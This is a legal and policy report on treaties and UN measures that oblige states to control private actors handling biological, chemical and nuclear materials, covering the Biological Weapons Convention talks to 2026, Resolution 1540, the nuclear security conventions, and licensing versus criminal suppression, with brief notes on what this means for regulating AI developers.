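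Penal legislation later became a regular subject. The Fifth BWC Review Conference, which was suspended in December 2001 and resumed in November 2002, set up annual meetings from 2003 on topics that included penal legislation and pathogen security. The Seventh BWC Review Conference (2011) called on parties to adopt legislative, administrative and judicial measures, including penal legislation. The Ninth, in 2022, ended without an agreed review of the individual articles, so the 2016 declaration is still the latest.

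These declarations can affect how the convention is interpreted, although they are not amendments, which take effect only for the states that accept them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The 1996 statement that the convention bans use looks like such an agreement, because it settles what the treaty covers. An invitation to "consider" extending a law to nationals abroad does not, because a state that considered it and declined would have done what the conference asked. The call for penal legislation lies between the two. It creates no separate duty, but a government with no criminal law on biological weapons would struggle to argue that it didn't need one after joining a consensus in favour of such laws.

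Practical guidance carries even less weight. UNODA's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) covers criminal offences, export licensing and the control of high-risk agents in detail, but its opening pages say that it has no formal status and adds no obligations.

### Two national laws

Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 follows the convention closely. It bans any person from the same five activities, uses the same test of whether the type and quantity of an agent have a peaceful justification, and sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Transferring an agent was not one of the five activities, so it was not a separate offence until Parliament made it one in 2001. The same 2001 law extended the offences to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

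The American Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 covered transfers from the start, along with knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to obtain such weapons. It also applied to offences committed anywhere "by or against a national of the United States", which goes further than the review conferences have asked. Its weakness was that prosecutors had to show that the accused held an agent for use as a weapon, which is difficult if the person has stored pathogens without telling anyone why. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence of possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that had no reasonable peaceful justification.

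Neither act, as first passed, required a laboratory to register or tell the government what it held. Both countries later added such controls through other laws.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, which would have given the convention something like the chemical treaty's system. The group's 1999 draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1999) had provisions on lists of agents, equipment and thresholds, an article on confidentiality and one creating an international organisation. The provisions on declarations alone took up about 45 pages. Governments would have had to report on sites such as vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories, many of them in private hands, and so would have needed laws to make the operators supply the data.

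On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His government argued that the arms control methods used for other weapons would not work in biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. It said that declarations and visits would burden honest companies, while a violator could work at an undeclared site or clean up before inspectors came. American officials also feared that visits would expose trade secrets and biodefence work, and that the protocol would weaken export controls.

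Supporters, including Britain and other members of the European Union, replied that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a secret programme harder to hide, though they did not claim that the protocol could prove compliance. They also said that the text already protected confidential information. Britain still held a version of this view in 2019, describing the problem as one of "transparency, insight and candour" rather than of counting objects such as fermenters.

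The American case against the protocol is strongest on whether it could catch a determined violator, and weaker on its more modest purpose of making governments keep track of their own laboratories. CBW Events notes that routine international visits encourage states to keep their declarations accurate, and that without such visits governments have less incentive to implement a treaty rigorously at home. Nobody has been able to test either argument, because the negotiations stopped and the protocol never came into force.

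### The Working Group of 2023 to 2026

The parties did not agree to take up verification again until their 2022 review conference. The conference created a Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven topics, one of which is national implementation. The group has had 60 days for substantive meetings over four years. It works by consensus, so any party can block its report.

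The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would encourage states to review and update their laws on dual-use materials and technologies, name contact points, adopt voluntary codes of conduct, and encourage private laboratories to uphold the highest safety and security standards. None of this would oblige a state to pass a criminal law or license a laboratory. One reason, according to CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025), is that national implementation is by definition each state's own responsibility, so the parties together can do little except encourage and assist. Money also limits implementation. The Philippines told the Working Group that "budget allocation is the highest form of policy implementation".

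The draft's plans for verification could eventually matter more to private laboratories. The draft would create another working group, open to all parties, to consider mandatory declarations and on-site measures. Under the 2025 text, this group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The chair of the existing Working Group, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, suggested in August 2026 that the 2027 conference might put some elements of the package into effect immediately, but on verification the package provides only for further negotiation.

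Delegates have settled most of the wording of the working group's report. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded that the share of passages agreed, either formally or in informal talks, rose from roughly 60 per cent at the start of the February 2026 session to 75 per cent at its end. By late August it had reached 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures somewhat overstate progress, because delegates left the hardest passages until last and no state is bound by its agreement to any paragraph unless the group adopts the whole report.

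Several disputes remained after the August session:

- Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporters want to keep the final decision. Delegates agreed one paragraph on transfer restrictions in August but not all of the related text.
- The parties disagree over whether their annual meeting may take decisions between review conferences, and over how far the new bodies must work by consensus.
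- The United States objected to letting donors that are not parties, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for assistance.
- Some states insist that all verification measures be legally binding, while others would accept a mixture.

In February the United States had also proposed limiting the verification talks to Articles I and II, which cover a state's own weapons and their destruction. That would have excluded Article IV, and therefore the question of whether governments control private actors. Many delegations resisted, and by the end of August the group had agreed on most of the passage on the talks' scope, using language from Article I.

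The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish the report. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that day that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance. He also warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making the means to develop such weapons easier to obtain. If the group adopts its report, the 2027 review conference must decide whether to act on the recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

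## What Security Council Resolution 1540 requires

Unlike the chemical and biological weapons conventions, Resolution 1540 has bound every member of the United Nations since the Security Council adopted it on 28 April 2004. It also covers nuclear weapons, and the missiles and other unmanned systems designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### How the Council bound every state

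Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose binding measures once it finds a threat to international peace, and under Article 25 all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The preamble to *Resolution 1540 (2004)* contains the finding that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". According to a Chatham House briefing paper, the Council was following its own 1992 declaration, but this time it also set binding rules.

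US President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in September 2003. The exposure of the A. Q. Khan network, a smuggling ring that sold nuclear technology, added to the urgency. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves for months before they consulted the other ten. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials wanted a vote before May because Pakistan, the member with the strongest misgivings, would then take over the Council's presidency. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favour (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004).

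The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which bound 191 states, about seven months after Bush's request. The 2005 Amendment to the nuclear material convention took almost eleven years to enter into force.

The Council saved time only on the first step, though, because states must still legislate "in accordance with their national procedures".

### What states must do

Paragraph 1 prohibits governments from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. It makes no exception for armed groups that a government regards as allies.

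Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to develop, make, obtain, keep, move, pass on or use any of these weapons or the systems that deliver them. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who assist or finance the work. These requirements are more explicit than Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention. The ban applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", so terrorism is the main concern but not a condition, and a trafficker who only wants money is also covered. The text does not rely on any definition of "terrorist", as Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, and this spared the Council a long argument.

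Paragraph 3 turns from banning weapons to controlling the things people need to make them. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials", and specifically must:

- (a) account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- (b) protect them physically;
- (c) maintain border controls and police work against illicit trafficking and brokering;
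- (d) control exports, transit, re-export and trans-shipment (moving cargo from one carrier to another on its way elsewhere), along with the financing and transport of such trade, check on end users, and penalise violations.

Subparagraph (d) also covers businesses that don't handle weapons. National controls should cover a bank that finances an illegal shipment of centrifuge parts, or a freight company that carries it, as well as the exporter. In the debate before the vote, at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), South Africa warned that the duties might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics because so many of these materials have ordinary uses.

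The scope of states' duties under Resolution 1540 depends on what counts as "related materials". A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or national control lists. Pakistan objected that some of these arrangements, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have restricted membership and that their lists could not bind non-members. If Pakistan is right, a non-member may have fewer items to control than a member does. "Means of delivery" is defined more narrowly, as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use", which excludes an ordinary crop-spraying plane even if it is loaded with anthrax.

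Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws in paragraph 2 and "appropriate effective" measures throughout paragraph 3, but sets no standard for judging them. Switzerland complained that the words were imprecise. France saw an advantage in this, since the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. The resolution is still somewhat firmer than the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires "any necessary measures", because it lists the subjects that national controls must cover. A country with no export controls is plainly in breach, but it is much harder to say whether a country with a weak export law and few customs officers to enforce it has done enough.

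Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, or change the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OPCW. The resolution therefore adds most to the duties of states that had never joined the treaties, and least to those of states that already fully carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

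### What the resolution only asks for

The binding paragraphs begin with "decides", while others begin with weaker verbs, such as "calls upon" or "invites". Pakistan's representative, Munir Akram, said after the vote that legal obligations arose only from paragraphs 1 to 5, which the sponsors had grouped together at Pakistan's request.

In paragraph 4, the Council "decides" to set up a committee but only "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* still describe states as "called upon" to report, and let them choose the format and contents. A state that has good laws but never reports them is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that reports on time but has no laws.

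The Council also only calls for national control lists (paragraph 6), even though it requires states to control exports. Exporters can hardly obey an export law, and customs officers can hardly enforce it, unless the law specifies which items it covers. Paragraph 7 invites richer states to help those that lack the means to comply. Paragraph 8 includes a call to "work with and inform industry and the public" about their obligations, the only place where the resolution mentions industry.

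Paragraph 10 calls for "cooperative action" against trafficking. The United States urged states to read this alongside its Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments intercept suspicious shipments. But China had already persuaded the sponsors to delete a reference to interdiction. The paragraph allows only action consistent with international law, so it creates no new right to board ships.

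### Who counts as a non-state actor

A footnote in the resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. The definition depends on whether the actor has state authorisation for those activities, regardless of who owns an organisation or what it wants. In the debate, the American representative described non-state actors more briefly as "those not authorized by the State".

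A private contractor that builds warheads for a nuclear-armed government is not a non-state actor under this definition, and neither is a chemical company that complies with its licence. The company becomes one if it starts making nerve agent outside its licence, as does a technician who takes some of its sarin home. Paragraph 2 does not cover lawful industry, but paragraph 3 does, because the duty to secure and control materials applies regardless of who holds them.

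The definition also leaves out governments' own weapons programmes, an omission South Africa criticised as ignoring a threat to peace. The words "any State" may create another gap, because a firm that makes weapon parts for a foreign government could claim to act under that government's authority. Its home state would then have to rely on export controls to stop it. The footnote also leaves unclear whether the definition covers a private laboratory in a country with no licensing system. No law forbids the laboratory's work, but a government's silence probably does not amount to "lawful authority".

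This definition would be a poor model for a treaty on AI developers if used alone, because most of the companies that train the most capable models operate lawfully. It would cover a group that stole a model or trained one in violation of a licensing law, but not a careless licensed company.

### The dispute over the Council as lawmaker

More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak in the open debate of 22 April 2004. Nearly all agreed that terrorists should not get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they disagreed about whether the Security Council's fifteen members could make laws for the rest.

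The sponsors argued mainly that the Council could act faster than states could negotiate a treaty. Britain said that only the Council could act "with the necessary speed and authority", and that nobody knew how long a treaty would take to negotiate or whether states would agree on one. It cited the Tokyo subway attack and the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States as proof that some people were able and willing to use such weapons. Singapore accepted that a treaty would be ideal but thought there was no time. New Zealand was uneasy about the process but valued the resolution because the Council could restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the main treaties.

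Among the opponents, Indonesia argued that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and warned that Council lawmaking would upset the balance with the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, told the Council's president the day before the vote that the Charter did not envisage "legislative and treaty-making powers" for the Council. Nambiar also wrote that India generally supported the draft, but would not accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if those standards conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

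Pakistan objected that the threat might be real but was not imminent, so it did not justify Chapter VII. It also argued that existing treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation, and that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes should not oversee non-proliferation. Pakistan and Cuba both feared that a powerful state might treat a Chapter VII resolution as permission to use force.

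Legal scholars have debated whether the Security Council can legislate for all states. The Council created tribunals and ran territories in the 1990s, but Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, argues that until 2001 it used such powers only in response to particular conflicts. Resolution 1373, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, changed that by imposing general duties on all states to fight terrorism. Lavalle (2004), in *A Novel, If Awkward, Exercise in International Law-Making*, argues that Resolution 1540 went further because it contained "entirely new rules", whereas the General Assembly had already endorsed the rules in Resolution 1373. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, says it is revolutionary to treat the Council as a legislator, since lawyers had long held that no international legislature exists. Critics also point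 to Article 26 of the Charter, which makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for arms regulation and submitting them to the members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already obliged its parties to pass penal laws, as Pakistan's own argument implied, so some of the resolution's duties were not entirely new. The rules on financing, brokering and trans-shipment went further than the convention's text, and nearly all the duties were new for states outside the treaties.

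The sponsors revised the draft three times, answering some of these points. They added references to disarmament and made clear that no state had to join a treaty. Britain said that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Several governments then accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate but that the urgency justified this case. Switzerland wanted states to treat the rules as provisional and suggested replacing them with a treaty in the medium term. Pakistan also hoped that treaty negotiations would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities".

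No such treaty has followed. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (March 2026), the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan still called the resolution "the only universal, legally-binding instrument" of its kind. States have mostly behaved as though the resolution binds them. India sponsors a regular General Assembly resolution on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and its UN mission reported adding a paragraph that takes note of Resolution 1540. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that in February 2026 India trained officials from nine Asian and African countries to carry out Resolution 1540. The Council has renewed the committee's mandate several times, including two unanimous renewals in 2022.

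This practice is good evidence that states accept Resolution 1540 itself. It is much weaker evidence that they accept a general power of the Council to legislate, because a government can help carry out one resolution while opposing the next. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, similarly argues that the Council has no general legislative power but that 1540 remains binding. Wang adds that the Council learned from 1540 and has largely avoided such resolutions over the past decade. Imposing duties on AI developers in the same way would require the five permanent members to agree, and would meet the same objection about consent.

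### What the committee can do

Paragraph 4 created the 1540 Committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members. France told the Council in 2004 that the committee would take every decision unanimously, and presented this as the best guarantee of fair treatment. Unanimity also lets any member block a decision, including one about its own conduct.

The committee has no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory or question a firm. Pakistan said on the day of the vote that it would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, and the resolution gives nobody the power to demand it. In the debate, Japan suggested that the committee advise countries on how to correct "specific, concrete violations". Instead, the committee compiles a table of each state's laws, called the 1540 matrix, and in practice does not declare states in breach. Germany said in 2004 that only the Council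 as a whole could be the final judge of compliance.

Most of the committee's work is therefore assistance, which states have to request. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) describes how the committee matches these requests with offers of help from 46 states and 20 organisations. The committee had received five new requests that year. It and its experts also visited four states, at their invitation, to help prepare or review voluntary action plans. In September 2025 the committee approved its first technical guide, a voluntary one on export controls, more than 21 years after the Council made those controls compulsory.

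The experts also talk to companies. In March 2026 they met the head of global trade law at the logistics group DHL, who described how the company screens shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists. Such meetings can show officials how a careful firm works, but the committee has no power to make other firms follow its example. Only their own governments can regulate them.

### The committee in 2026

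In November 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032. The vote was unanimous, although Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations as difficult. After five years, and again before the next renewal, the committee must review how well states are carrying out the resolution (United Nations, 2022).

Since then its members have struggled to agree on routine business. They went through six drafts of a work programme for 2025 and adopted none. They adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who worked on it, told UNODA's newsletter that it balanced members' priorities and deliberately left out subjects likely to cause disagreement.

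The committee relies on a Group of Experts, which should have nine members. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), only six were in post by mid-March 2026, and the committee had no chair because Council members were still bargaining over who would lead which committee. The United States, as that month's Council president, had to deliver the annual briefing in the chair's place.

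The United States and Russia disagree about how freely the committee's experts should work. The experts' proposals currently go to the committee under a no-objection procedure, so one member can stop an expert from attending a workshop. The United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia wants the experts to act under the committee's strict direction. The United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, describes the dispute as of August 2025. Russia rejected giving the committee functions of "control and oversight" and warned against using the resolution to interfere in states' internal affairs. The American delegate accused Russia of keeping experts away from events, including a forum on national implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The delegate also accused China of blocking the 2025 programme with false claims about how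 export controls affect trade, and China denied this.

Russia is right that the Council gave the committee no power to police states. But an expert who explains export licensing at a seminar is not controlling anyone, and governments that want this help lose it when a single committee member objects.

The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. The committee agreed on how to conduct it in December 2025. Its experts have begun updating the matrices, and states had until the end of May 2026 to send new information for them. Navalta said that the schedule had to allow for the vacancies among the experts and for slower translation after UN staff cuts. Britain wants the review to produce clear recommendations for strengthening the resolution, but the committee can adopt them only if all fifteen members agree.

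## What the nuclear security conventions require

Resolution 1540 obliges states to secure nuclear material but does not specify how. Two conventions are more detailed. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material deals with guarding plutonium and uranium in peaceful use and punishing people who steal them. The 2005 Nuclear Terrorism Convention deals mainly with punishment but covers a wider range of radioactive substances.

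### From shipments to facilities

The 1980 text, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, set standards of protection only for international transport, from the sender's facility in one country to the receiver's facility in another. A government had to ensure "as far as practicable" that material on such a journey had the protection described in an annex. It also could not authorise an export without assurances that the material would be protected on the way. The standards therefore did not apply to plutonium stored at a factory before shipment.

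The articles on crimes and on recovering stolen material did apply to material within a state's own borders. If someone stole uranium from a university reactor, the state had to be able to punish the thief, but the convention did not oblige it to make the university secure the uranium. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that the negotiating states regarded physical protection as a domestic matter.

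Governments became more willing to accept common rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in July 2005 the parties adopted the Amendment, which extended the duty to protect nuclear material to material within their own borders and to nuclear facilities. The Amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties to take effect, and it reached that threshold in April 2016 when Nicaragua became the 102nd to accept it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016). Parties that have not accepted it are still bound only by the duties in the 1980 convention.

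### Article 2A and the licence holder

The amendment renamed the treaty the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. Its main addition is Article 2A, which requires each state party to run a system of physical protection to prevent theft and sabotage, find missing material quickly, and limit the effects of radiation if sabotage succeeds. The state must set up a legal and regulatory framework, name a competent authority to carry it out, and take whatever other measures are necessary. It must also apply twelve "fundamental principles" as far as is "reasonable and practicable".

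Some of the principles describe what the framework should contain. The state should license or otherwise authorise nuclear activities, inspect facilities and transport, and have effective sanctions for operators that break the rules. The competent authority should have enough legal power, expertise, money and staff. It should also be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy, since officials whose job is to get reactors built may be reluctant to shut one down because of poor security. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no such conditions for its national authorities.

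Principle E concerns private actors most directly. The state should ensure that "the prime responsibility" for carrying out physical protection rests with licence holders, such as reactor operators and companies that ship nuclear material. This is compatible with Principle A, which makes the state "entirely" responsible for the whole system, because Principle A is about setting up and maintaining that system, while Principle E is about the daily work within it. The operator has to guard the site and control who enters, and the regulator checks that it does. If a guard falls asleep and a thief gets in, the regulator can penalise the operator, but other countries can complain only to the government. The convention thus covers careless licensed companies, which Resolution 1540's ban on non-state actors leaves out.

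Other principles call for several layers of defence, so that a thief who gets past one still faces another, and for emergency plans that licence holders and authorities rehearse. Nearly all the principles use the word "should". This wording and the "reasonable and practicable" clause make a breach hard to prove unless a state has no nuclear security law or no competent authority.

A state may also exempt material that it reasonably decides does not need this system, given the material's type and quantity and the threat to it. The treaty does not cover military material, although its preamble records an understanding that states protect such material stringently. The convention therefore does not require a government to set security rules for a company that processes uranium for warheads, though the company must follow any rules the government does set.

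### Protection graded by type and quantity

A thief who wants to build a bomb has more use for highly enriched uranium than for ordinary reactor fuel, and for kilograms of it rather than grams. The convention's annexes therefore sort material into three categories, with stricter protection for the more dangerous ones. For fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, the categories depend on how much uranium-235 there is, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction:

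| Category | Amount of uranium-235 | Minimum protection for storage during an international shipment |
|---|---|---|
| I | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, but guards must be in close contact with response forces, and only people judged trustworthy may enter |
| II | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entrances |
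| III | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

A consignment with 6 kg of uranium-235 is thus in Category I. If the sender split it into two shipments of 3 kg each, the annex's wording seems to put both in Category II. Plutonium reaches Category I at only 2 kg. Fresh uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent, which includes most new power-reactor fuel, is in Category III at most, but it moves to Category II once a reactor has used it. States may lower some other used fuel by one category while it gives off more than 1 gray of radiation an hour at one metre, a dose that would soon injure anyone who tried to carry it away.

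These minimum levels bind states only for international transport. For domestic material, Principle H calls for a "graded approach" based on the threat, the attractiveness of the material and the consequences of theft or sabotage, but it sets no quantities or minimum levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed but non-binding recommendations, which it began revising in 2025. Two countries could each keep 6 kg of highly enriched uranium at a research reactor, guard it quite differently and both claim to comply.

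### The acts that states must punish

Parties to the amended convention must make the following acts crimes when people commit them intentionally:

- handling nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property or the environment;
- stealing nuclear material, embezzling it or obtaining it by fraud;
- moving it into or out of a country without lawful authority;
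- attacking a nuclear facility, or interfering with its operation, in order to cause the same kinds of harm through radiation or in the knowledge that this is likely;
- demanding nuclear material by threats or force;
- threatening to use nuclear material or attack a facility to cause such harm, or threatening a theft or an attack to force a person or a government to do something;
- attempting most of these acts, taking part in them, organising them, or deliberately helping a group to commit them.

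The Amendment added the offences of smuggling, sabotage, organising an offence and helping a group commit one. Every offence requires intention, so an operator that neglects its fences commits none of them. The state has to deal with such an operator through its licensing rules.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention grew out of a 1998 Russian proposal, according to Atomic Archive's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005)*. Its offences depend largely on what a person intends. States must punish anyone who possesses radioactive material, or makes or possesses a device, intending to kill or seriously injure people or do substantial damage. They must also punish anyone who uses such material or damages a nuclear facility with the same intent or to coerce a government. Threats, attempts and complicity are crimes too.

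"Radioactive material" includes substances other than uranium and plutonium, such as the caesium in some hospital equipment. A person who hides stolen caesium and plans to scatter it with explosives commits an offence under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. The older treaty does not cover the theft or the plan, because caesium is not nuclear material.

The newer convention generally doesn't cover purely domestic cases. According to *Criminalization Requirements and Other Relevant Provisions* (2023), a leaflet from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), it mostly does not apply if the crime takes place in a single state, the suspect and the victims are nationals of that state, the suspect is found there, and no other state has grounds for jurisdiction.

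### "Extradite or prosecute"

Both conventions aim to stop suspects from escaping justice by crossing a border. A party that finds a suspect in its territory must either extradite the person to a country with a claim to try the case or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Suppose a Norwegian technician steals highly enriched uranium from a research reactor in Japan, and police later find the technician in Chile. All three countries are parties to the amended physical protection convention, under which the case would proceed as follows:

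1. Each country should already have made the theft a crime and given its courts jurisdiction. Japan has jurisdiction because the theft took place there, and Norway because the suspect is Norwegian. Chile must have jurisdiction simply because the suspect is there and it has not extradited the person, even though the crime has no other connection with Chile.
2. If Chile is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it, it must detain the suspect or otherwise make sure that the person stays available. It must promptly notify Japan and Norway.
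3. Japan or Norway may ask for extradition. If the country asking has an extradition treaty with Chile, the convention automatically adds the theft to the crimes that the treaty covers. If there is no treaty and Chilean law requires one, Chile may treat the convention as the legal basis, but it does not have to.
4. Chile may not refuse solely because it regards the theft as a political offence. It need not extradite if it has substantial grounds for believing that the real purpose of the request is to punish the suspect for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.
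5. If Chile does not extradite, for whatever reason, it must submit the case to its own authorities for prosecution "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay". Japan and Norway must supply any evidence they have. Chile then reports the outcome to the IAEA, which informs the other parties.

Submitting the case does not guarantee a trial. Chilean prosecutors might decide the evidence is too weak, especially if most of the witnesses are in Japan.

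The rule binds only countries that have joined the convention. If the technician had fled to Iran, which is not a party, the convention would not oblige the Iranian government to do anything. A country that had accepted only the 1980 text would have to act on the theft, but it might have no law against nuclear smuggling or sabotage, because the original convention did not require one.

### No inspections and few reports

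The physical protection convention does not provide for inspections. IAEA inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites under other agreements to check whether governments have diverted material to weapons. They do not assess whether a site's guards could stop a thief.

Secrecy is one reason for the lack of outside checks. A published account of a site's alarms and guard rotas would help thieves, so Principle L asks states to keep such details confidential, and Article 6 lets them withhold information that would endanger security. Secrecy also conceals weak security from outsiders, who have to rely mainly on public information, as the NTI Nuclear Security Index does.

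Article 14 of the convention requires each party to inform the IAEA of the laws and regulations that give effect to the convention, and the IAEA passes this information to the other parties. The article sets no deadline or format. At a conference in 2022, the parties urged those that had not yet reported to do so "without further delay", but the conference record, the IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022), does not give their number. Oman, which accepted the Amendment in June 2022, had still not submitted its legislation by February 2025, according to NTI. States need not report on prosecutions in purely domestic cases.

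Governments that want an outside opinion can invite the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, whose experts review national rules and visit sites. The states that ask for a review may well be those with the least to hide. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) recorded five of these review missions between July 2024 and June 2025. In the same period, the agency helped 13 countries, including Viet Nam and Yemen, develop their nuclear security laws and regulations. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) noted "a significant funding shortfall" in parts of the agency's nuclear security work.

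A country worried about a neighbour's poorly guarded reactor has few legal remedies. The convention lets parties take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but also lets them opt out. China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia are among those that have.

### Membership and reviews

By July 2025, 27 of the convention's 165 parties, including Iraq and Lebanon, had not accepted the Amendment. Nine others, including South Africa and Belarus, had accepted it since March 2022. Only Liberia joined the original convention in that period, so Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Venezuela, which attended the 2022 conference as observers, remained outside it. Iran and Egypt are the most notable absentees because both have nuclear reactors.

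The first review conference under the Amendment met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. Of the 129 parties at the time, 106 took part. They concluded that the amended convention was adequate in light of "the prevailing situation", while noting that new reactor designs and other technologies were changing the risks. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month earlier, and according to NTI, the American delegate condemned Russia's "brazen and irresponsible" actions at Ukrainian nuclear facilities. But the convention does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict.

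The parties' conclusion is weak evidence that nuclear material is well protected. They judged the convention's text rather than each other's security, which they had no power to inspect. The parties had also unanimously supported the convention at an earlier conference in 1992, when it set no standards for protecting material within their own borders.

The Amendment required only one review conference. *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (Davenport, 2022) explains that later ones take place only if a majority of the parties request them, at intervals of at least five years. Enough parties requested a second conference, which is due to meet in Vienna in April 2027.

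## Regulating lawful industry and suppressing illicit actors

Treaties generally control private actors through licensing or suppression. Licensing applies to activities that are lawful and useful, for which the state issues permits, collects data, inspects and reports to other states. Under suppression, the state makes the activity a crime, then investigates, prosecutes and extradites offenders. The amended nuclear material convention uses both approaches, with regulators holding companies accountable for guarding uranium badly and criminal courts trying people who steal it.

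### What each approach yields and costs

Licensing gives a government information even when nobody breaks the law. Officials learn who holds a dangerous material, where it is and how much there is, and they can check reports against each other. If an exporter reports sending 40 tonnes to a foreign buyer who reports receiving 30, officials can investigate the discrepancy. Suppression yields information mainly when the police have a suspect, and most of it is about that suspect. A country may have no prosecutions because it has no offenders or because nobody is looking for them.

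Licensing burdens every honest firm, including the great majority that would never have misused anything. Firms have to keep records, apply for permits and admit inspectors who might see trade secrets, while the state has to pay for a permanent office. A criminal ban puts very little burden on lawful firms. The state still needs investigators and prosecutors, but a small country can often use its ordinary police and courts. This probably makes a criminal statute attractive to governments with little industry to supervise.

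Licensing fails when someone with a secret workshop never applies for a permit, or when a firm uses its permit as cover for illegal trade. Efforts to suppress illicit actors fail when a parliament passes a law that nobody enforces. This is hard for other states to detect, because the text of a law doesn't show whether it is enforced.

The two approaches also support each other. Licensing needs criminal law behind it, because the threat of losing a licence does not deter someone who never had one. Licensing also makes prosecution easier. Where the law requires a permit, holding the material without one can itself be an offence, so the prosecutor does not have to prove a plan to hurt anybody. The American biological weapons law of 1989 did require such proof.

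### Where the weapons regimes stand

The table runs roughly from suppression towards licensing.

| Regime | Duties concerning lawful holders | Duties concerning illicit actors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Few; it deals mainly with punishment | Criminalise possession or use with intent to harm; extradite or prosecute |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "Necessary measures" to prevent misuse, with no required licences or declarations | Prohibit weapons work, with no explicit duty to pass a penal law |
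| Resolution 1540 | Secure and account for materials; control exports, brokering and transit | Ban weapons work by non-state actors, along with helping and financing it |
| Nuclear material convention, as amended | License, inspect and penalise operators | Criminalise theft, smuggling and sabotage; extradite or prosecute |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Collect data from firms, declare sites, admit international inspectors, keep to quantity limits | Pass penal laws that also cover nationals abroad; give legal assistance |

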